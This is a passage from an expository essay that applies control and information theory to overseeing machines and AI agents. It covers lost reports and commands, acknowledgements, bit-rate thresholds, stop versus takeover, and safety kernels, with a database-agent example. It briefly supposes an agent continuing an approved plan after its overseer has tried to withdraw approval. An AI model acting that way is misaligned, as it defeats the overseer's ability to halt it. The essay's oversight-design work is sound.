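Extra routes also help. Hespanha and Mesquita give the condition for a network of links that fail independently, where each relay passes on the newest estimate it has. A cut is a set of links whose failure would separate the sensor from the controller. For every cut, the probability that all its links fail at once, multiplied by the square of the largest growth factor, must be below 1. With *a* = 1.5, one link that loses 60 per cent of messages isn't good enough, since 0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35. Two such links in parallel are good enough, because both fail together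 only 36 per cent of the time, and 0.36 × 2.25 = 0.81. Two cables in the same duct might well fail together, in which case the second adds little.

### Lost commands

A stop command has to arrive only once. Suppose the overseer sends it at every step until it arrives, each attempt succeeds with probability *c*, and *x* grows by a factor of *a* after each failure. The probability of *j* failures before the first success is *c*(1 − *c*)^*j*, and by then *x*² has grown by a factor of *a*^(2*j*). This gives the same sum as before, so the expected value of *x*² when the system stops is finite only if *c* is above 1 − 1/*a*². With *a* = 2, that expected value is four times the value of *x*² at the first attempt if *c* = 0.8, and infinite if *c* = 0.7.

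Steering is harder because the overseer has to keep sending new commands, each based on what the earlier ones did. Schenato and colleagues compared two cases. In one, the overseer always receives an acknowledgement within the same step when a command gets through. In the other, there are no acknowledgements.

With acknowledgements, the overseer always knows which commands the system has received, so losing a command doesn't make the estimate worse. Engineers can then design the best estimator and the best controller independently, and the best command is a fixed multiple of the estimate. Each link also has its own critical arrival probability. In the one-number model, both are 1 − 1/*a*², and a better report link can't make up for a command link whose arrival probability is below that value.

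Without acknowledgements, each command adds uncertainty because the overseer isn't told whether it arrived. Suppose the overseer sends a correction of −10 over a link that works half the time. The real change is either −10 or 0, so the best prediction, −5, is off by 5 either way. With a correction of −2, the prediction would be off by only 1. Larger corrections therefore leave the overseer less certain of the system's state, and the best command has to balance the strength of the correction against the uncertainty it adds.

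Schenato and colleagues proved that the best controller in this case is in general nonlinear, meaning it is no longer a fixed multiple of the estimate, and they found no usable formula for it. *Optimal linear LQG control over lossy networks without packet acknowledgment* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2008) therefore derives the best linear controller and compares it with the acknowledged case.

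The two critical values also become linked. For the one-number model with noise-free reports, Schenato and colleagues proved that the expected squared size of *x* stays bounded if and only if

*a*²(*r* + *c* − 2*rc*) < *r* + *c* − *rc*

The bracket on the left is the chance that exactly one of the two messages, the report or the command, gets through in a given step. The right-hand side is the chance that at least one does. So among the steps in which any message gets through, the share with only one must be below 1/*a*². The table shows the effect for *a* = 1.2.

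| Reports that arrive | Commands that must arrive, with acknowledgements | Commands that must arrive, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 31% | 44% |
| 35% | 31% | 71% |

If the two links are equally good, each must deliver more than 46.8 per cent of its messages when there are no acknowledgements, and more than 30.6 per cent when there are. In the first row, acknowledgements do not change the threshold, because an exact report of the new state already shows whether the last command worked.

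Schenato and colleagues found that when losses are moderate, systems perform similarly with and without acknowledgements, which makes the simpler system without them attractive. In *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss*, Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola (2019) proved that performance is still always worse without acknowledgements, even when several actuators (the motors, valves or brakes that carry out commands) each have their own link. Their proof assumes that every report arrives.

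Acknowledgements can also go missing, leaving the overseer unsure whether a command arrived. The overseer then has to allow for two possibilities after one unconfirmed command and 1,024 after ten. If this happens often, Hespanha and Mesquita advise putting the controller next to the actuator.

Schenato and colleagues give similar advice after simulating a two-part robot arm that has to balance upright with a motor at only one joint. A controller beside the motor did better than a remote one because its commands couldn't go missing. They say closer is always better, but their own thresholds imply an exception. In their set-up, a report must cross both links in the same step to reach the local controller. With *a* = 1.2 and 40 per cent arrival on each link, only 16 per cent of reports get through, which is below the critical value. A remote controller with acknowledgements would be above both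 of its thresholds at the same arrival rates.

### Do nothing or repeat the last command?

Schenato and colleagues compared these two fallbacks in a simulation with *a* = 1.2, perfect reports and half of the commands lost. Across 10,000 runs, applying no input gave the lower cost and worked better with a badly tuned controller.

If a command goes missing, repeating the previous one can overshoot the target. Suppose *x* is 10 and *a* is 1.2. A command of −12 brings *x* to zero, so the next command should be about zero. If that command goes missing and the machine repeats −12, *x* ends up at −12, further from the target than it started. Applying no input instead would leave *x* at zero.

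Schenato and colleagues warn that their simulation is only one example. They justify applying no input when a command is lost by noting that the commands in their model average zero, so zero is an unbiased guess at the missing one. For a hovering drone, "no input" here means its normal hovering thrust.

Casbolt and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of the two rules. Neither was better in every case, but applying no input was better when losses were high or when strong commands carried only a small penalty. Both rules could stabilise the same systems, so the choice affected how well control worked but not whether it was possible.

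The overseer can also send a plan. Hespanha and Mesquita describe controllers that put the next several commands into each message, so the actuator can keep following the last plan it received. This works as long as the system behaves roughly as the plan assumed. Overrides need more care because an AI agent that continues with an approved plan after losing contact may be acting on an approval the overseer has since tried to withdraw.

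### Control capacity

Commands can also arrive but have the wrong effect. A brake may grip too weakly or too hard, and an instruction to an AI agent may change its behaviour less than the overseer intended. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) gives a single measure that covers both lost commands and unpredictable ones. In its model, a command *u* has the effect *B* × *u*, where *B* is a random number drawn afresh at each step. The overseer knows how likely each value of *B* is, but not which value will be drawn.

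Control capacity is the fastest rate at which commands can shrink *x* towards zero, in bits per step, where one bit means halving it. The overseer can keep the system stable if the capacity is above log₂ *a*, the rate at which the system grows, and can't if it is below. Since different averages gave different thresholds for reports, Ranade and Sahai define a capacity for each power *η* of the size of *x*:

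*C*(*η*) = the largest value, over all *d*, of −(1/*η*) log₂ E[|1 + *B* × *d*|^*η*]

Here E means the average over *B*, and *d* is the strength of the command relative to *x*. If each command works perfectly with probability *c* and otherwise does nothing, the best *d* is −1, which cancels *x* whenever the command gets through. The capacity is then (1/*η*) log₂(1/(1 − *c*)). For squared size (*η* = 2), this is 1.66 bits when *c* = 0.9 and 0.87 bits when *c* = 0.7. A system that doubles at every step needs one bit, so *c* = 0.9 is enough but *c* = 0.7 is not.

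Setting this capacity equal to log₂ *a* gives a critical arrival probability of 1 − 1/*a*^*η*. This is 1 − 1/*a*² for squares and 1 − 1/*a* for absolute size, the same values as for missing reports. Lost reports and lost commands are equally harmful by this measure, at least in the one-number model.

The strictest version of the measure requires *x* to stay within a fixed bound with certainty. Ranade and Sahai call the corresponding limit the zero-error capacity, and it is zero if there is any chance that a command does nothing. A brake with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on each attempt can't guarantee a bound on any system with *a* above 1, because it will eventually fail enough times in a row for *x* to exceed any bound the designer sets.

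An unreliable brake that never fails completely can do better. If its effect is always between 50 and 150 per cent of what the overseer asked for, a command that aims to cancel *x* leaves at most half of it. The zero-error capacity is then one bit, and the brake can guarantee a bound for any growth factor below 2. Information about the actuator can make up for poor hardware. If a sensor reveals beforehand whether the effect will be above or below 100 per cent, the overseer can adjust the command to leave at most a third of *x*, which raises the limit from 2 to 3.

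As with repeated commands, a guarantee against rare disasters therefore requires a firm limit on consecutive failures, not just a low failure rate.

### Acknowledge the effect, not the sending

An acknowledgement helps only if it shows the overseer what happened to the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out when the electrical system signalled the valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light did not show the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators, also misled by a high water-level reading, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

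The presidential commission that investigated the accident described the light as an indicator of the signal. The operators had some evidence of the effect, since the pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, and they attributed the heat to that leak.

In the one-number model, a false acknowledgement is worse than none. Suppose *x* is 10, *a* is 1.2, and a command of −12 goes missing. With no acknowledgement, an overseer who knows that half of all commands fail would estimate *x* at 6 and know that this could be off by 6 either way. With a false acknowledgement, the overseer would estimate *x* at zero and see no reason to send another command. The real value is 12, and after three more steps without a report it is almost 21.

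An order to stop the database agent could produce several kinds of acknowledgement:

- The control panel has sent the order.
- The agent's server has received it.
- The agent's main process has ended.
- The database has received no new commands for a minute, and nothing the agent started is still running.

Only the last describes the effect the engineer wants. The main process could end while a script it started kept deleting records. Checking the effect also takes longer, and that delay counts as part of the time the overseer spends without a report.

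### Why no number of confirmations is enough

When messages can be lost, the overseer and the system cannot remove all doubt by confirming each other's confirmations. Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem or the two generals' problem, and Jim Gray, a database researcher, described it in a well-known 1978 account.

Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but either loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived, and so on.

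Suppose some finite exchange of messages guarantees that the two generals attack together, and take the shortest such exchange. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or the two might not act together. The last message therefore makes no difference, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The only remaining possibility is an exchange of no messages, in which both generals attack without communicating, and they had ruled that out from the start.

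Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained this in terms of common knowledge in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. They proved that two sides need common knowledge to be certain of acting together, and that no exchange of messages can create it if any message might fail to arrive.

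Handing over control can run into the same problem. Suppose a self-driving truck will let go of the steering only if it is certain that a remote driver has taken over, and the driver will start steering only if it is certain that the truck has let go. Over an unreliable link, neither condition can be met. More confirmations make a mismatch less likely but can't rule it out. The designer has to decide which mismatch is less dangerous, both steering at once or neither steering, and write the rules so that any failure results in that one.

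Shutdown is easier because only one side has to act. The system can stop as soon as the command arrives, whether or not the overseer knows it has arrived. The overseer can keep sending the command until reports show that the system has stopped. Extra commands do no harm because they have no effect on a system that has already stopped. After *n* attempts, the chance that none has arrived is (1 − *c*)^*n* if losses are independent, so with *c* = 0.7 it falls below one in 100,000 after ten attempts. If the link is dead, that chance stays at 100 per cent however often the overseer tries, and the system will stop only if it has a fallback that doesn't need a command, such as one triggered by the loss of a heartbeat signal.

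## How many bits does an override need?

The thresholds for lost reports assume that each report that arrives gives the state almost exactly. Many reports contain far less information. A warning light is either on or off, and a log entry that reads "60 per cent complete" rules out very little. Engineers measure the information in a report in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* situations. For systems like the one-number model, engineers can calculate how many bits per step it takes to keep errors from growing without limit.

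### The data-rate theorem

Sahai and Mitter give an example in which one bit per step is enough. The growth factor *a* is 1.5, the noise can push *x* by up to 0.5 either way, and *x* starts at zero. The overseer learns only whether *x* is above zero, and sends a correction of −1.5 if it is and +1.5 if it isn't. Suppose *x* is somewhere between 0 and 2. Growth stretches that range to between 0 and 3, the correction shifts it to between −1.5 and 1.5, and the noise widens it to between −2 and 2. The same happens with the signs reversed when *x* is between −2 and 0, so *x* always stays between −2 and 2.

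The general rule comes from tracking the overseer's uncertainty. Let *D* be the width of the range in which *x* might lie, and *W* the full width of the noise, which is 1 in the example. Growth multiplies *D* by *a*. A report of *R* bits can divide the range into 2^*R* equal parts and pick out one of them, which divides *D* by 2^*R*. The noise then adds *W*:

next *D* = *a* × *D* / 2^*R* + *W*

If *a* is smaller than 2^*R*, the width settles at *W*/(1 − *a*/2^*R*). Otherwise it grows without limit. The overseer therefore needs *R* above log₂ *a*, which is 1 bit per step for *a* = 2, about 0.58 for *a* = 1.5 and about 0.26 for *a* = 1.2. If *a* is below 1, errors stay bounded without any reports.

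At a rate below one bit per step, some steps have no report. With *a* = 1.2, one bit every three steps is enough, because errors grow by a factor of 1.73 in that time and the bit halves them. One bit every four steps is too little, because errors more than double between reports. Gupta and Murray point out in *Lecture Summary* that on an error-free link, only the long-run average rate has to be high enough.

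When the state consists of several numbers, the range becomes an area or a volume. Each step multiplies that volume by the product of the growth factors above 1, while the parts of the state that shrink by themselves need no reports. The required rate is therefore the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors above 1, a result known as the data-rate theorem. The drone with growth factors of 1.5 and 1.2 needs more than about 0.85 bits per step (0.585 + 0.263).

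Any rate above the threshold keeps the error bounded, but a rate just above it allows very large errors. In the example with *a* = 1.5, one bit per step keeps *x* within 2 of zero, two bits keep it within 0.8 and three bits within about 0.62. Even with perfect reports, the latest noise could push *x* up to 0.5 from zero.

The theorem allows the sensor and the controller unlimited memory and computing power, so real equipment may need more bits. It also assumes that the noise can take any value within its bounds. Sahai and Mitter give an exception in which *a* is 4 but the noise is always exactly +1 or −1. An overseer who knows *x* then needs only one bit per step to learn which value the noise took, even though log₂ 4 is 2. If the noise can instead be arbitrarily large, the sensor needs a scale that adapts its range, according to Gupta and Murray, because a gauge that stops at 100 cannot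 distinguish 101 from 1,000.

### Why average capacity is not enough

On a link that loses messages, comparing log₂ *a* with the average number of bits that get through may not be enough. A standard measure of this kind is Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a link can carry messages with as few errors as the users want, provided they are willing to wait. For a link that delivers packets of *L* bits with probability *r*, the capacity is *r* × *L*.

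Suppose *a* is 2, each packet contains ten bits and 60 per cent of packets arrive. The capacity is 6 bits per step, six times the threshold of 1, but the expected squared error still grows without limit. Franceschetti's *The Complex Braid of Communication and Control* gives the condition for keeping it bounded, which is that the factor by which squared uncertainty changes in one step must average less than 1. That factor is 2² = 4 when a packet is lost and 4/2²⁰, practically zero, when one arrives. The average is about 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the squared uncertainty grows by 60 per cent per step on average.

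Bigger packets can't help, because the lost ones alone push the average above 1. The same critical arrival probability applies here, 75 per cent for *a* = 2, and small packets raise it to about 76 per cent at three bits and 80 per cent at two. A link that always delivers two bits per step has only a third of the ten-bit link's capacity, yet it keeps the squared error bounded.

Capacity doesn't account for delay. With *a* = 2, an uncorrected mistake about *x* becomes 1,024 times as large in ten steps, so the overseer's chance of still being wrong about old events has to shrink faster than old mistakes grow. Sahai and Mitter defined a measure for this, called anytime capacity. For a given *α*, a link's anytime capacity is the highest rate at which the chance of still having something wrong from *d* or more steps ago is at most a constant times 2^(−*αd*). They proved that keeping the average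 of |*x*|^*η* bounded requires an anytime capacity of at least log₂ *a*, with *α* set to *η* log₂ *a*.

For the squared error with *a* = 2, *α* is 2, so the chance of an uncorrected mistake has to fall to a quarter of its previous value with each further step. On the link above, the chance that no packet has arrived for *d* steps is 0.4^*d*, which falls only to 40 per cent with each step. The link's anytime capacity at *α* = 2 is therefore zero.

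The proof turns a control system into a way of sending messages. A sender hides a message in the noise. A controller that keeps *x* small must have cancelled that noise, so anyone who knows the controller's commands can work backwards to the message. Any link good enough for control can therefore carry such a message, with old parts of it becoming certain at the required speed. Sahai and Mitter also proved a converse, that enough anytime capacity makes control possible, at least when the sensor receives confirmation of which packets arrived.

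Their paper compares controlling a system over an unreliable link with only observing it. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and the link loses half of all reports. A controller using this link can't keep the expected squared size of *x* bounded. But if another controller with a good link is already holding the system steady, a spectator can follow it over the bad link with bounded error, because the spectator's mistakes don't feed back into the system. A dashboard that works well for an auditor while software controls the system may therefore be inadequate for someone who has to take over from that software.

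A stronger guarantee needs a more reliable link:

| Measure of the link | What the link provides | What the overseer can guarantee about *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon capacity | As few errors as desired, after a long enough wait | Very large values are rare, but averages may be infinite |
| Anytime capacity | The chance that an old message is still wrong falls exponentially with its age | A chosen average, such as the mean square, stays bounded |
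| Zero-error capacity | No errors at all after a finite wait | *x* never leaves a fixed range |

The last row applies whenever corrections have a maximum strength, as they do in practice. If the strongest correction is 10 and *a* is 2, an overseer can't bring *x* back once it is above 10, because growth then adds more than the correction removes. Sahai and Mitter concluded that an overseer with limited strength needs a zero-error capacity of at least log₂ *a*. Random losses reduce that capacity to zero, as they do for commands. But if the same ten-bit link never lost more than three packets in a row, it would always deliver at least ten bits every four steps. That is 2.5 bits per step, which is enough for *a* = 2.

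### Staying in a safe set

Most overrides aim to keep a system within a safe set, the collection of states that count as acceptable, rather than near one point. A truck, for example, has to stay in its lane but not exactly in the middle. The invariance entropy of a safe set is the lowest rate of information that makes it possible to keep the system inside the set.

In *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, Kawan (2020) explains the definition of invariance entropy by counting command sequences. A controller that has received *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* states, so it can choose between at most 2^*n* command sequences. Let *N*(*T*) be the smallest number of sequences needed so that, from every safe starting state, at least one of them keeps the system safe for *T* steps. The invariance entropy is the long-run value of log₂ *N*(*T*) divided by *T*. It is one bit per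 step if *N*(*T*) doubles with every extra step, and zero if 50 sequences are enough however long the system runs.

Kawan studied chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly and make the future hard to predict. For a large class of them, the invariance entropy is at least the system's total instability minus the part of that instability that never leads out of the safe set. A marble rolling around a bumpy bowl is a loose illustration. Nobody can predict its path for long, but keeping it in the bowl takes no information because the sides hold it in.

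In the extreme case, the safe set contains an attractor, a region that draws in nearby states and keeps them. The difference is then zero, and Kawan proved that the controller needs no continuing flow of information if the system satisfies certain controllability conditions. The controller only has to steer the system to a state from which the attractor draws it in. The data-rate theorem would give a positive rate for the same system because it treats all instability the same way.

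These results are for systems without noise. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2017) shows that with noise, a controller can need information even when errors shrink by themselves. In one of its examples, *a* is 0.5, noise can push *x* by up to 3 either way, corrections can be at most 1, and *x* has to stay between −4 and 4. From *x* = 4, the system could reach 5 if the controller did nothing, so the controller has to push down. From *x* = −4, it has to push up. It needs one bit at every step to know which way to push, although the data-rate theorem gives a rate of zero.

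A short calculation shows where that bit comes from. Let *Q* be the width of the safe set, 8 in this case, and *W* the width of the noise, 6. Suppose a report places *x* in an interval of width *m*. After one step the interval has width *am* + *W*, and it still has to fit inside the safe set, so *m* can be at most (*Q* − *W*)/*a*. Covering the whole safe set takes at least *Q*/*m* such intervals, and the report has to identify one of them. The required rate is therefore at least

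log₂ *a* + log₂ [*Q*/(*Q* − *W*)]

Rungger and Zamani proved that this bound also holds for controllers that store earlier reports. The first term comes from the data-rate theorem, and the second is the extra bits needed when the safety margin is narrow.

| Growth factor *a* | Noise | Safe set | Bits needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ±0.5 | ±2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | ±0.5 | ±20 | At least 0.62 |
| 0.5 | ±3 | ±4 | 1 |
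| 0.5 | ±3 | ±6 | 0 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±1 | No finite number is enough |

The first row is Sahai and Mitter's example, so no scheme can do the same job with less than one bit. In the last row the noise is as wide as the safe set, and the only correction that works is exactly −*x*, which the controller can't calculate from a rounded value. If the safe set is any wider than the noise, a finite rate is enough, so a designer who can't improve the reports may get the same benefit by widening the margin.

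The margin also matters in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (Yao, 2026), which constructs a system whose starting state contains an endless list of instructions, each +1 or −1. To remain exactly in the safe set, the controller has to follow the next instruction in every unit of time, which takes one bit per unit of time for ever. But wrong moves have exponentially less effect the later they are made. If the controller follows the first *N* instructions and then does anything, the system always stays within 0.74*e*^(−*N*) of the safe set.

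With a tolerance of 0.01, the controller needs only five instructions, totaling five bits, however long the system runs. A smaller tolerance raises the total, but the long-run rate remains zero. Yao built this system to settle two mathematical questions that had been open for more than fifteen years, and an ordinary machine is unlikely to resemble it. But it proves that whether an overseer needs a continuing supply of information can depend on whether the safety requirement is "never outside" or "never more than slightly outside".

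### Stopping and taking over

Stopping a system takes a finite number of bits if the stopped state stays safe by itself, because the overseer needs no more information once the system has stopped. The order to stop is a single bit. Taking over the steering of an unstable system instead requires the links to carry bits at a rate above the threshold for as long as the overseer is in charge.

The overseer also has to learn when to stop the system, but this takes little information. If an alarm can come at any of 1,000 steps or not at all, there are 1,001 possibilities, and identifying one of them takes about ten bits. Steering the system at one bit per step over the same period takes 1,000 bits.

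But those few bits have to arrive on time. Rungger and Zamani describe a system that alternates between two states until, at some unpredictable step, it moves to a third and stays there. The controller must then switch to a different command immediately. Over 1,000 steps the system can produce at most 2,002 different histories, so about 11 bits are enough to identify one. Yet the controller needs a link that can carry one bit at every step, because the change could come at any of them. A link for stop decisions can therefore carry very little information on average, but it can't be slow or intermittent.

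The order to stop has these modest requirements only if the stopped state is safe. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls, so its overseer has to land it first, and landing is a takeover. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, some of which take irreversible actions. The database agent is a case in between. If the engineer stops it halfway, the files stay as they are, but customers may keep placing orders in the old database while the website reads from the new one. The two copies then differ more over time, and someone has to make a series of correct decisions to reconcile them. Designing stopped states that need no such attention is a separate problem from communicating the stop.

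In a takeover, the person may be the slowest part of the path from the system's state to the command. The data-rate theorem applies to that whole path, including anyone who reads the reports and decides. Suppose an error doubles every half-second, so the path must carry more than two bits per second. An operator who chooses between two commands once a second supplies at most one bit per second. No improvement to the screen or the radio link will let that operator steer the system. They could still stop it, or set a target for a local computer that makes the fast corrections.

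### Do agents have too much variety for people?

Some writers conclude from the limits of human attention that people can't oversee AI agents at all without machine help. Their argument goes back to the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, formulated in the 1950s. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) gives a modern statement of the law, in which the variety of a set is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things in it. If disturbances have variety *V_D* and the regulator's responses have variety *V_R*, then the variety of outcomes is at least *V_D* − *V_R*. For example, a driver needs brakes for pedestrians and wipers for rain, and a driver with only one control couldn't respond to most hazards.

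Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this to companies that run many AI agents. They argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents, the tools they can use and the freedom they have, while the variety a human mind can handle is fixed. Past some point the agents' variety must exceed what people can handle, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They propose multiplying what people can handle through automated triage, summaries and rules for escalating difficult cases. They would block any deployment in which human variety times this gain is less than the agents' peak variety.

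The mathematics doesn't establish that much. The first inequality is *H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*), where *H*(*A*) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, *H*(*O*) is the variety of the overseers' behaviour, and *H*(*A*|*O*) is the uncertainty that remains about the agents' behaviour once the overseers' behaviour is known. The right-hand side is the information the two share, which can never exceed *H*(*O*), so the inequality holds for every overseer, even one who does nothing. The conclusion depends on the comparison between human and agent variety, which Telukunta and colleagues state as a requirement but don't derive.

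In Girolami and colleagues' account, Ashby's law also assumes that if the regulator always gives the same response, all the variety of the disturbances reappears in the outcomes. A stop button breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent can go wrong in 1,000 ways and the overseer can either let it carry on or stop it. With only two responses, the law would predict at least 500 different outcomes. But if stopping leads to the same safe state in every case, there is only one outcome, and two responses are enough. Girolami and colleagues note that what matters is whether the desirable states can be reached, not how many states can be reached.

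An override therefore only has to match the variety among behaviours that threaten the safe set and call for different responses. An agent that can phrase a harmless email in a million ways doesn't need a million kinds of supervision. Telukunta and colleagues partly accept this by defining *H*(*A*) as the variety of behaviour "requiring regulation", but they then treat it as growing with everything the agents can do.

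A weaker form of the argument holds. If 1,000 agents each ask for a yes-or-no approval once a minute, and any combination of answers might be right, the overseers have to supply 1,000 bits per minute. A person who can decide ten cases a minute supplies ten. Requisite variety in this sense rules out case-by-case approval by one person, but that person can still halt the whole fleet with one bit. The bit count also doesn't measure the effort behind each answer, since a reviewer may have to read a hundred pages of logs to reach one correct "no".

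*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law more carefully, arguing that a one-off audit can't be the only check on agents that keep choosing new paths. It calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". It also adds a useful test for legal requirements. A regulator can maintain a condition only if someone has made it measurable, a channel reports it, and a decision rule connects the report to an intervention. A company that promises to treat customers fairly but keeps no records that could reveal unfairness fails this test, however many people watch its agents.

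### The capacity of a reviewed AI

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to put a number on oversight by treating the AI as a noisy link. In this "governed delegation channel", each task has a correct answer of 0 or 1. The AI gets it wrong with probability *ε*₀ if nobody reviews the task and with a lower probability *ε*₁ if someone does, and reviewers can check at most a fraction *B* of the tasks. Azevedo proves that the capacity, in bits per task, is

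(1 − *B*) × [1 − *h*(*ε*₀)] + *B* × [1 − *h*(*ε*₁)]

Here *h*(*ε*) = −*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event of probability *ε* will happen.

Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a review catches 70 per cent of its errors, so that *ε*₀ is 0.2 and *ε*₁ is 0.06. The capacity is 0.28 bits per task with no review, 0.48 if reviewers check half of the tasks and 0.67 if they check all of them. These figures assume that a log shows which answers someone has reviewed. Without the log, checking half of the tasks gives only 0.44 bits, because users can't tell which answers are more reliable.

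The theorem's other assumptions are less realistic. Errors must be independent across tasks, and reviewers must choose tasks at random, regardless of their content or what happened before. A sensible reviewer would instead focus on suspicious cases, and Azevedo leaves that adaptive case unsolved. Achieving almost no errors below capacity also requires coding information across long blocks of tasks, which doesn't help someone who has to approve a single bank transfer.

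This is also an average capacity, so Sahai and Mitter's objection applies wherever mistakes compound. A wrong answer in a batch of unrelated questions doesn't affect the others, but an early wrong step in the database job can spoil everything built on it. How quickly reviewers catch that step then matters as much as the share of steps they catch. The formula measures how much of the right answer remains after review, but it can't show whether anyone would stop a dangerous action in time.

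### Counting bits for an AI agent

No one knows the growth factors of an AI agent, or whether it has any. The obstacle is the same one that supervisory control theory faces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences in advance. A figure like 0.85 bits per step has no meaning for the database agent, and an engineer who estimated such a figure from past jobs would have no reason to expect it to hold for the next job.

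The counting argument behind the thresholds assumes much less. With *n* bits, an overseer can select among at most 2^*n* courses of action, whether the system is a drone or an AI agent. Rungger and Zamani apply their theory to a system with three states and no growth factors. Two of the states are safe, but each requires a different command and nobody can predict which will come next, so the controller needs one bit per step. If the unpredictable choice came up only at every second step, the controller would need half a bit per step on average. For an agent, the requirement depends on how often situations arise that call for different orders and that the overseer couldn't have predicted.

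Testers can put a lower limit on the number of bits an override needs by constructing cases. Suppose the database agent asks permission for 20 deletions in an hour, and any of the 20 might lack a backup. There are about a million combinations of safe and unsafe deletions, each with its own correct set of answers, so the path through the engineer has to carry 20 bits in that hour. An engineer with time for only five decisions can't get every case right, however good the logs are. The engineer could reject the whole batch with one bit, but that would also block the safe deletions.

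## Can the system be made safe when nobody can see it?

The thresholds so far show how much information an overseer needs to steer a system or stop it in time. A designer can also prepare for periods with no information by restricting the system, while the reports are still good, to states from which it can reach safety without them if they stop.

### The eyes-closed safety kernel

Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, work out this restriction for a vehicle whose sensors may fail. They divide the world into an internal system, which is the vehicle and always knows its own state, and an external system, such as a cat in the road, which the vehicle may lose sight of at any moment. The calculation then goes as follows:

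1. Work out every place the external system could have got to by each moment after the last sighting. This growing region is the forward reachable set.
2. For each state of the vehicle, check whether some manoeuvre, chosen at the moment sight is lost, avoids the whole region at every later moment.
3. Keep only the states that pass. These make up the eyes-closed safety kernel.

Laine and colleagues treat this as a game in which the vehicle commits to a manoeuvre and the obstacle makes the most dangerous possible response to it.

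Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second straight towards a person who can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the car takes 3 seconds to stop after it starts braking. The car counts as safe if it stops before it reaches the person.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance the car has covered | Distance the person may have walked towards it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8.3 m | 1.5 m | 9.8 m |
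| 2 s | 13.3 m | 3.0 m | 16.3 m |
| 3 s | 15.0 m | 4.5 m | 19.5 m |

The kernel therefore contains this car only while the person is more than 19.5 metres away. At 25 metres the car's actions need no restriction, because it can still brake in time if its camera fails. At 18 metres it should already have slowed down, even with a perfect view.

Sight makes no difference to this distance for a car that can only brake, because braking at once is its best option either way. Sight helps when the right manoeuvre depends on what the obstacle does. A car that can see the cat may swerve through a gap the cat could have entered but didn't, while a blind car has to avoid that gap. This is why Laine and colleagues describe the safe set of a vehicle that never loses sight as strictly larger than the kernel.

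They also extend the method to obstacles the vehicle has never seen, by assuming that one could be anywhere beyond its sensor range. If the car in the example can see only 15 metres in fog and brakes as hard as before, it has to slow to about 8.6 metres per second.

The guarantee lasts only for the period that the designer chose for the calculation, unless the results stop changing as that period gets longer. In the paper's example, two simulated cars must never touch, and the results stop changing within five seconds. The controlled car can keep its distance indefinitely because its top speed is 4 and the other car's is 3. If the person in the example above must never touch the car, stopping the car is not enough, because the person can walk up to it.

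The calculation is also slow, because it solves two equations over a grid of all possible states, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Once it is done, the vehicle only has to look up the stored answer, which takes milliseconds.

The most important condition is that the vehicle immediately detects that it can no longer see. If detection takes one second, the vehicle travels another 10 metres and the person another 1.5, so the safe distance rises from 19.5 to 31 metres. If a faulty camera keeps showing an empty road, the vehicle never starts the manoeuvre. Laine and colleagues leave detection to other research and promise safety only for failures the vehicle detects.

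An overseer watching from outside can apply the same reasoning by treating the overseen system as the unseen part. The forward reachable set is then everything the system could have done since the last report. Limits on an AI agent's access can bound that set, even though no one can compute it from the agent's intentions. Suppose a gateway lets the database agent delete at most 100 records a minute, and the company could restore up to 2,000 by hand. The engineer must then be able to halt the agent within 20 minutes of the last report. A log that updates once an hour is too slow unless the gateway's limit is lowered to 33 deletions a minute.

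### How the permitted region shrinks

A total blackout is the extreme case. More often the overseer or the controller has an estimate of the state and a bound on how wrong it could be. Control barrier functions are a common way to keep such a system within its safe set. A barrier function *h* gives each state a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller may let the margin fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

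rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) explains this as a requirement to slow down near the boundary. If *h* is the distance to a wall and *α* is 0.5 per second, a car may approach at up to 10 metres per second from 20 metres away, but at only 2 metres per second from 4 metres away. A program called a safety filter changes the driver's or autopilot's intended command as little as possible to satisfy the rule.

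An estimate can be wrong, so its margin has to be larger. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition

*h*(estimate) ≥ *γ* × *M*

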